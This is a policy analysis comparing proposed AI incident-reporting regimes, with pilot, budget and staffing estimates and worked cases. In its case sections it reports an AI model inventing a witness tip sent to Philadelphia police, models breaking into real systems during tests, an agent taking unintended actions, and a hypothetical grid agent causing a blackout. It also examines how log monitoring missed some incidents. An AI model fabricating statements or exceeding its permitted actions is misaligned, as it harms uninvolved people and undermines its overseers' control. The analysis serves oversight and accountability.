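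| AIIRH | Less detailed data for the public, redacted reports for contributors | Sensitive specifications stay within government |
| FAS | Reports go to the relevant working groups, with no plan for the public | Some details, such as testers' identities, stay with the coordinator or the group's lead agency |
| Ortega | Companies receive security orders, with no plan for the public | No specific rule |
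| CNAS | As much of the review board's findings as possible | Proprietary and classified details |

FAS wants to give defenders as much time as possible before a dangerous capability becomes public, which is a good reason for caution. If a researcher announced that a model could break into water treatment plants, attackers could use it before the plants had fixed their vulnerabilities. FAS would therefore restrict both what reports contain and who sees them. Companies would leave out their training data, training methods and the model's architecture, because thieves might use these to build a rival system. But an investigator may need some of that information to find out why a model failed.

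However, secrecy should have an end date. Once the water companies had fixed their systems, publishing the method would be less risky, and operators elsewhere could check whether they had the same weakness. Ortega's orders would go to AI companies but not to the hospitals, schools and small software firms that use their models, so his regime also needs some form of public notice.

An agency can often publish the lesson from an incident without releasing the report itself. For example, it could warn hospitals that AI agents with access to one medical database have used saved passwords to enter others, so that hospitals know what to check, without naming the developer or the hospital involved. Naming a company is more useful when its customers need to act, or when its own explanation is wrong, as Microsoft's was.

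### Signs of failure

An agency can receive thousands of reports and still prevent very little. Wei and Heim describe learning as a cycle that continues after the investigation, with organisations making changes and then monitoring whether they work. The process can break down at any stage, and an agency could watch for these signs:

| Stage | Sign of failure | What the agency could measure |
|---|---|---|
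| Discovery | Victims and journalists notice incidents before companies do | Share of incidents that outsiders reported first |
| First notice | Companies promise details that never arrive | Share of notices with a completed follow-up |
| Routing | Agencies pass a report around and nobody acts | Time until a named official takes charge |
| Investigation | Officials repeat the company's own explanation | Share of cases in which investigators examined logs or reproduced the failure |
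| Correction | Companies ignore the recommendations | Share of recommendations that companies adopted and tested |
| Publication | A warning appears after others have made the same mistake | Time between finding the cause and issuing a warning |

Failures to fix reported problems are the easiest to overlook, because the number of reports can keep rising while nothing improves. The people who file reports may notice before officials do. Some railroads left the close call system because they thought it was ineffective, and an engineer who repeatedly reports a fault and sees it return has little reason to report it again.

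The most direct test is whether a fault the agency has already explained happens again at another company. But repeat incidents will also appear to fall if companies stop reporting them.

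## Starting with a pilot: first steps, staff and budget

A reporting agency needs trained staff, working software and people willing to send it reports, and no government will have all of these on the first day. CLTR proposes that Britain start small, with officials reporting the government's own AI failures. Americans for Responsible Innovation instead wants Congress to create the AIIRH by law and fund it from the beginning.

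### CLTR's three steps

Shaffer Shane recommended three immediate steps to DSIT in 2024:

1. Create a system for reporting incidents in the government's own use of AI in public services. Officials could do this by extending an existing transparency rule, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The reports could go directly to a government body, which might share them with the public.
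2. Ask regulators and experts where the most worrying gaps are. Their answers would also show who needs to take part in a reporting system and what would persuade them to.
3. Build a team in DSIT that can monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly with a pilot database. It would cover the most urgent gap first and might eventually take in every report that UK regulators receive.

Shaffer Shane calls the first step "low-hanging fruit". Ministers can tell departments to report incidents without passing a law or persuading any company, and the reports would give the new team real cases to practise on. But this step covers only one of the four groups of incidents that Shaffer Shane thinks DSIT would miss. For example, a company that caught someone using its model to develop a biological weapon would still have nowhere obvious to report it.

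### Extending the transparency standard

The ATRS is a framework that public bodies use to publish information about the algorithmic tools, including AI, behind decisions that affect the public. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), presents it as help for organisations unsure how to be open about such tools. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) mentions assessing people's eligibility for benefits as one use of these tools.

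Government departments and their arm's-length bodies have had to comply with the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard since February 2024, according to a minister's written answer (Murray, 2025, in *Public Sector*). The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* only recommends the standard for the wider public sector.

An ATRS record describes a tool rather than an incident. In the hypothetical benefits case, the record would explain how and why the department used its eligibility checker, but not that an update had stopped payments to 1,200 people. Extending the standard to incidents would require a new reporting form, a deadline for submitting it and someone to read the reports. The existing records would still save work, because a department could link each incident to its published description of the tool.

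Coverage is a bigger problem. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025, but this did not include arm's-length bodies. A private count, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, found 136 records from 73 public bodies, an average of fewer than two each. Murray told Parliament in February 2026 that no single mandatory mechanism counted every AI tool in operation (*Government Departments*, 2026). If a department reported no incidents, a central team could not easily tell whether the department's AI was working well, it had no AI, or incidents had gone unreported.

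The ATRS would probably also not have covered an incident that the government itself caused in 2026, because the AI agent involved was not helping anyone make a decision about a member of the public. The AI Security Institute was testing the agent, with internet access deliberately switched on, when it took consequential actions its operators had not intended. The AI minister described the case to Parliament in September (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*). The institute stopped the work, investigated and published the results, which is roughly what CLTR recommends as a first step. A rule for government incidents should cover tests as well as public services.

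### What Britain had done by late 2026

There is no sign that the government has taken the first step. The Government Digital Service's list of its work on the ATRS up to March 2026 includes a new version, support sessions for public bodies and a study of public trust, but not incident reporting.

The government has begun something like the second step, though mostly for cybersecurity. In March 2026, a parliamentarian asked how the AI Security Institute systematically receives information about incidents in critical infrastructure. The reply (Narayan, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*) described cooperation with AI developers but named no reporting channel.

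In another answer that day, Narayan said that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make providers of essential services report incidents caused by AI systems if they met the bill's threshold. A hospital would probably have to report an AI agent that broke into its patient records, but not a chatbot that told a man having a heart attack to wait.

The breakouts increased the pressure. In September Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask which reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face breach and whether they were adequate (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). In October the government said it would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses, and would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out (*Britain steps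 up national defences against growing AI risks*, Cabinet Office, 2026).

A week later, the government tabled an amendment to the bill to help it learn how AI cybersecurity incidents happen. Secondary legislation and an industry consultation will follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The bill was still in Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges*, 2026).

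Consulting experts and operators is close to what Shaffer Shane wanted, but looking for gaps through a cyber law would miss most cases of wrongly stopped benefits and most harm from AI companions. Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked more widely in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) and found ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, including the absence of mandatory incident reporting. It noted that voluntary cooperation with the AI Security Institute does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

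The third step has some funding. The government has committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents, though Narayan did not say how much each would receive. A further statement in October (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) promised a specialist capability for major incidents of this kind. Such a team could help contain a breakout, but it would not necessarily collect hundreds of smaller failures and look for a pattern, which is the purpose of CLTR's database.

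DSIT, which was supposed to take all three steps, no longer exists. In July 2026 the government divided its functions among other departments (*Machinery of government changes fact sheet*, 2026). The Cabinet Office and a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet are now responsible for AI, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. The Cabinet Office may find it easier than DSIT did to get reports from other departments, because coordinating departments is part of its job. But it would have to adopt a plan written for DSIT.

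### The American route through Congress

Croxton and colleagues ask Congress to establish the AIIRH by statute and appropriate money for it. A statute could protect confidential reports and make the hub harder to abolish, but this route takes time. Congress has not created the hub in the two years since the proposal, and the cyber reporting law it passed in 2022 still has no final rule.

Federal agencies moved faster without a new law. In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published key practices that set up voluntary channels for sharing control incidents and near misses with the three agencies, as Hoefer describes. These channels are closer to a pilot than to the AIIRH because they cover only advanced AI agents during training and evaluation.

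The House's 2026 proposal for the Defense Department resembles CLTR's first step because troops, officials and contractors would report failures in the department's own AI to a single programme. However, a statute would establish the programme, and the proposal was still a subcommittee draft when the law firm Wiley Rein described it in early June.

An office that begins without a statute can struggle to get funding. Egan and colleagues trace the finances of the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. It had up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. In July 2024 a federal technology fund promised it another $10 million, but agencies usually have to repay such grants within five years. By November 2025 NIST had received almost 60% of the grant and repaid 20%, and it was unclear which account the repayments came from. President Trump's budget request for 2026 would have cut NIST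 as a whole by almost a third. A statute would not remove this risk, because Congress would still have to approve money for the hub.

### Where the AIIRH's estimate comes from

Croxton and colleagues estimate that creating and maintaining the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year. In a footnote, they base the lower figure on the initial funding of the AI Safety Institute. For the upper figure, they cite the 2024 funding for the mandatory cyber reporting programme under CIRCIA, which was $73.9 million.

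That is almost three times the top of the range. Croxton and colleagues point out that the cyber programme is mandatory and involves writing regulations. They presumably reduced the figure because neither would be true of a voluntary hub, but they do not show how they got from $73.9 million to $25 million.

Neither reference measures the cost of handling reports. The AI Safety Institute mainly tested models and wrote guidance. CISA was not yet receiving mandatory reports in 2024 because the cyber programme's rule requiring them was not in force. The range is best read as a guess at the size of a small federal office.

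Egan and colleagues' itemized budget for an expanded CAISI is a better way to check it. They propose $59.2 million a year: $34.2 million for 100 staff, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. Each employee costs about $342,000, which is a $190,000 salary plus 80% for benefits and overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 29 people and $25 million for 73, with nothing left for contractors or software.

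### An illustrative staffing calculation

Whether 29 people would be enough depends on how many reports arrive and how long each one takes. The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that:

- the agency receives 5,000 reports a year
- sorting a report takes two hours
- staff investigate 2% of reports, at 200 hours each
- one employee works 1,600 hours a year on reports, after leave, training and meetings
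- one employee costs $342,000 a year, as in the CAISI budget

The figure of 5,000 is at least plausible, since the OECD's monitor adds 10 to 30 entries a day, or roughly 3,700 to 11,000 a year, from news articles alone. Sorting would take 10,000 hours and the 100 investigations another 20,000, which would require about 19 people and cost $6.4 million.

Suppose the agency also collects near misses, and this increases the number of reports tenfold. The true multiple could be far higher or lower, because near-miss ratios vary widely between industries. The effect depends on what staff do with the extra reports.

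| Scenario | Sorting hours | Investigation hours | Staff | Annual staff cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 reports, 2% investigated | 10,000 | 20,000 | 19 | $6.4 million |
| 50,000 reports, 2% investigated | 100,000 | 200,000 | 188 | $64 million |
| 50,000 reports, still only 100 investigations | 100,000 | 20,000 | 75 | $26 million |
| The same, with 15 minutes of sorting per report | 12,500 | 20,000 | 20 | $6.9 million |

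The first scenario fits within the AIIRH's budget. The second costs more than the entire expanded CAISI. In the third, staff costs alone would slightly exceed the top of Croxton and colleagues' range, mostly because people would spend 100,000 hours reading reports they would never investigate.

The last row shows how much the cost depends on sorting. If software grouped duplicates and a short form gave staff the facts they needed, near misses would add little to the cost. But faster sorting might miss the one report in a thousand that mattered, and the mistake would be hard to notice because nobody would look at that report again.

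The estimate of 200 hours per investigation may be too low. That is five weeks of one person's time, which could be enough for a faulty benefits update but probably not for a breakout involving hundreds of agents. If each investigation took 1,000 hours, even the first scenario would need 69 people and cost $23.5 million. On the other hand, the $342,000 figure is for scarce AI experts, and many of the people sorting reports would earn less. The table also leaves out computers, secure storage, lawyers and the time companies would spend writing reports.

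A pilot could replace most of these assumptions with measurements. After six months of reports from government departments, a team of five or ten people would know how long sorting takes, how many reports are duplicates and what an investigation involves. Legislators could then base the full system's budget on real workloads instead of the budgets of two unrelated offices. This is a strong argument for CLTR's approach even in the United States, where federal agencies could report their own incidents while Congress debated the AIIRH.

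A pilot confined to government would not show whether companies will report incidents, because civil servants don't answer to shareholders and are unlikely to worry about product liability. GovAI recommends a separate pilot in which regulators would try out safe harbours for developers that report early and candidly. A time-limited trial would let officials check whether this protection brought in additional reports before making it permanent.

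## Two events run through four designs

The best test of a reporting system would be a pilot with real cases. Until a government runs one, the next best is to follow single events through the four designs and see where each gives a definite answer. The first event is real. An AI model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, which did little or no damage. The second is a hypothetical power cut affecting 40,000 homes.

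### The false tip in Philadelphia

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses and developers, had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. At about 11:30 p.m. on 18 July, the model reached PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where police collect tips on open homicide cases, and filled in the tip form as if it were a witness.

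Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes the message, which includes the words "I recall seeing someone matching the description" and names a real street from the case page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic's instructions ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and any "destructive" submission, but they did not rule out filling in forms.

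The notification email went to the department's spam folder, and nobody there read it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic finds the tip in its test logs and stops the test | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 8 October | Officers meet Anthropic and then find the tip in their records | 82 |
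| 9 October | Anthropic publishes a report and the police issue a statement | 83 |

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) confirms the first date, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* confirms that the police heard on 7 October. Only Novaknown gives the exact date of discovery.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes this as criticism of the company for taking two months to report, but for the first 72 days Anthropic had nothing to report. It then took nine days to tell the police, and says it did so as soon as it had finished its technical review. Those nine days are still hard to defend, because Anthropic knew enough on 28 September to stop the test and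 therefore enough to send a two-line warning.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". In Philadelphia, the police department's spam filter and its practice of having people vet tips kept the impact small. If the message had reached a detective who believed it, officers might have spent days looking for someone who didn't exist, or questioned a man who happened to live on that street.

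### An invented power cut

Suppose a regional electricity company lets an AI agent manage its network. A software firm supplied the agent, which runs on a large developer's model. One evening the agent mistakes a faulty sensor reading for a dangerous overload and cuts power to 40,000 homes. Engineers restore the supply by hand six hours later, and nobody dies. The engineers blame the sensor at first, but on the fourth day they read the agent's logs and realise that the network was never overloaded and that the agent ordered the power cut.

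### What each design would do

CLTR wrote its plan for Britain, so its column assumes that both events happened there. DSIT stands for whichever department now has the job.

| Question | CSET | AIIRH | The Future Society | CLTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Philadelphia tip (real)** | | | | |
| Incident, near miss or neither? | Near miss, arguably an incident | Near miss, which it treats as a hazard | Near miss | No answer |
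| Must anyone report it? | Yes | No | No | Not at first |
| Who files? | Anthropic | Anthropic or an employee, if they choose | Anthropic, if it chooses | Nobody at first |
| Who receives it? | An independent outside body, but no answer on which | The hub, probably at NIST | A national database | DSIT, if it later widens the system |
| What does the public learn? | Perhaps nothing, unless the event is "significant" enough to investigate | A less detailed record, possibly without Anthropic's name | No answer | No answer |
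| **The power cut (invented)** | | | | |
| Incident, near miss or neither? | Incident | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| Must anyone report it? | Yes | No | Yes | Not at first |
| Who files? | The electricity company, and perhaps both suppliers | Anyone who chooses, including an engineer | No answer on which company | Nobody at first |
| Who receives it? | Probably an energy regulator | The hub, probably at NIST | A national database | DSIT, if it later collects regulators' reports |
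| What does the public learn? | Lessons from an investigation | A less detailed record | No answer | No answer |

The designs almost entirely agree about what happened. The main doubt is about the tip, because CSET's first paper counts "intangible" harm, and a false statement in the records of a murder case might qualify. This makes little practical difference, since Dixon and Frase's later paper would require reports of both incidents and near misses.

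Under The Future Society's proposal, Anthropic would not have to report the tip, and probably would not have to even if the consequences had been much worse. If detectives had believed the message and held an innocent man overnight, that would be an incident under the OECD's definition because it would have violated his rights. But it would match none of The Future Society's examples of what companies would have to report, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed and no weapon was involved. Anthropic's lawyers could reasonably conclude that reporting was optional.

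CSET's broader duty would have covered the tip, but also much else. In a related test, Anthropic told Claude to fill out forms and stop before the final step. According to Novaknown, Claude submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. Some of those submissions could have caused harm, though probably not all, and without a minimum severity Anthropic might have had to report every one that could.

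The tip is hard to classify under a narrower rule that covers only near misses stopped by luck or the last safeguard. The spam filter was not the last safeguard, because the police say a person would have vetted the tip before anyone acted on it. But nothing on Anthropic's side stopped the message, so from the company's point of view the outcome was luck. The rule would have to specify whose safeguards count. Probably only the reporting company's own should, since an AI developer cannot rely on other people's spam filters.

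CSET's and The Future Society's designs both require someone to report the power cut. The AIIRH and CLTR's plan do not, for different reasons. Reporting to the AIIRH is always voluntary. Its staff would no doubt see the blackout on the news, but they would learn only that the power had failed, and they could not demand the agent's logs.

CLTR's first step covers the government's own AI systems, so it applies to neither event, because the users were a private laboratory and an electricity company. If a British police force had used the same model to sort tips, and the model had invented one, the first step would probably apply. Shaffer Shane wants DSIT to know about misaligned agents eventually, so the plan recognises the gap that the tip falls into but does not close it at the start.

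### Who files, who receives and who finds out

Anthropic built the model and ran the test, so it is clearly the one that should report the tip. Three companies share responsibility for the power cut, much as with the hospital's chatbot. The developer may be the only one that knows whether the same model is running other networks, but CSET does not say whether the developer would have to report separately. If each company assumed that another had filed, the agency might receive no report.

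A report about the tip has a less obvious recipient than one about the blackout. The blackout report would go to an energy regulator, but a laboratory test that reaches a police website belongs to no particular sector. CSET's federated framework needs a default recipient for cases like this, and CSET does not name one.

A report to an agency also might not reach the Philadelphia police. The duty CSET proposes is to tell an outside body, and Croxton and colleagues mention federal departments, not city police, when they describe whom the hub would warn. Fortune reports that Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, but none of the four designs clearly requires a company to warn the people its system affected. The simplest remedy would be to add a question to the report form about who was affected and whether the company has told them.

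The public learned more about the tip than any of the four designs would guarantee. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, but the police disclosed that Philadelphia was involved. The AIIRH might have published a record naming neither Anthropic nor Philadelphia, and CSET's investigators might never have taken up a message that sat in a spam folder. The public learned this much only because Anthropic chose to search its logs and publish what it found, and another company might have done neither.

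In the power cut, by contrast, forty thousand households would know about the harm immediately, but somebody would need to tell them that an AI agent had caused it. CSET's investigation would probably tell them. The Future Society would make sure that the government knew, but doesn't say whether the households would.

### No report before discovery

The police were called 81 days after the tip. Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, so a duty to report could have shortened only the last nine. None of the four designs sets a numerical deadline, so the table applies three from existing laws and proposals, counted from Anthropic's discovery on 28 September. It is unclear whether nine days would count as "timely" under CSET's design.

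| Deadline after discovery | Report due by | Compared with 7 October |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 29 September | 8 days earlier |
| 72 hours | 1 October | 6 days earlier |
| 15 days | 13 October | 6 days later |

Counting a 24-hour deadline from the event would not have helped either, because the deadline would have expired on 19 July. Companies might watch their systems more closely if they faced a penalty, but they cannot report an event that nobody has noticed.

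Other people could not have filled the gap. CSET would let the public report, but no member of the public had seen the tip. Even a police officer who had opened it would have read a vague message from an anonymous witness, with no sign that a machine wrote it. The AIIRH would let employees report without their employer's permission, which might have helped during the nine days after 28 September but not before.

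In the invented power cut, the harm is obvious within seconds, but nobody recognises it as an AI incident until the fourth day. Ordinary electricity rules would probably require the company to tell its regulator about the blackout at once. A duty to report AI incidents would not apply in practice until an engineer read the agent's logs, and it might never have applied if the engineers had kept blaming the sensor.

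Better record-keeping would not be enough, because the evidence of the false tip was in Anthropic's test logs all along. The company began reviewing old tests in July, starting with its cybersecurity tests. It left the tests it considered lower-risk, including the one involving the false tip, until last.

A company can miss incidents even when it searches hard for them. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left some cybersecurity tests connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of such tests and disclosed three break-ins on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January, which went unnoticed for at least six months. Staff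 found these transcripts in August because they were gathering company records for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine.

Anthropic next scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. On 9 September it reported finding no other cases as serious as the four break-ins. It found the police tip 19 days later. The scan may not have covered that test, or may have missed a politely worded form because it was looking for intrusions.

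Software that reported incidents automatically would still have to recognise them. An instruction to flag attempts to break into a server would not have caught the tip, since the model used a public form in the ordinary way. The message was harmful because it was false, and to see that, a reviewer had to know that the witness was an AI model.

A duty to monitor would do more than a shorter deadline. A rule could require companies to check the logs of any test with live internet access within seven days and report what they found within another 24 hours. Under that rule, the agency would have known by 26 July, 73 days before the police did, provided the reviewer recognised the problem. None of the four designs includes this duty. CSET's comes closest by suggesting that governments explore automated data collection, which would gather the logs but not oblige anyone to read them.

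Such a rule would be burdensome for a company that runs millions of tests, and some companies might disconnect the tests from the internet instead. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".
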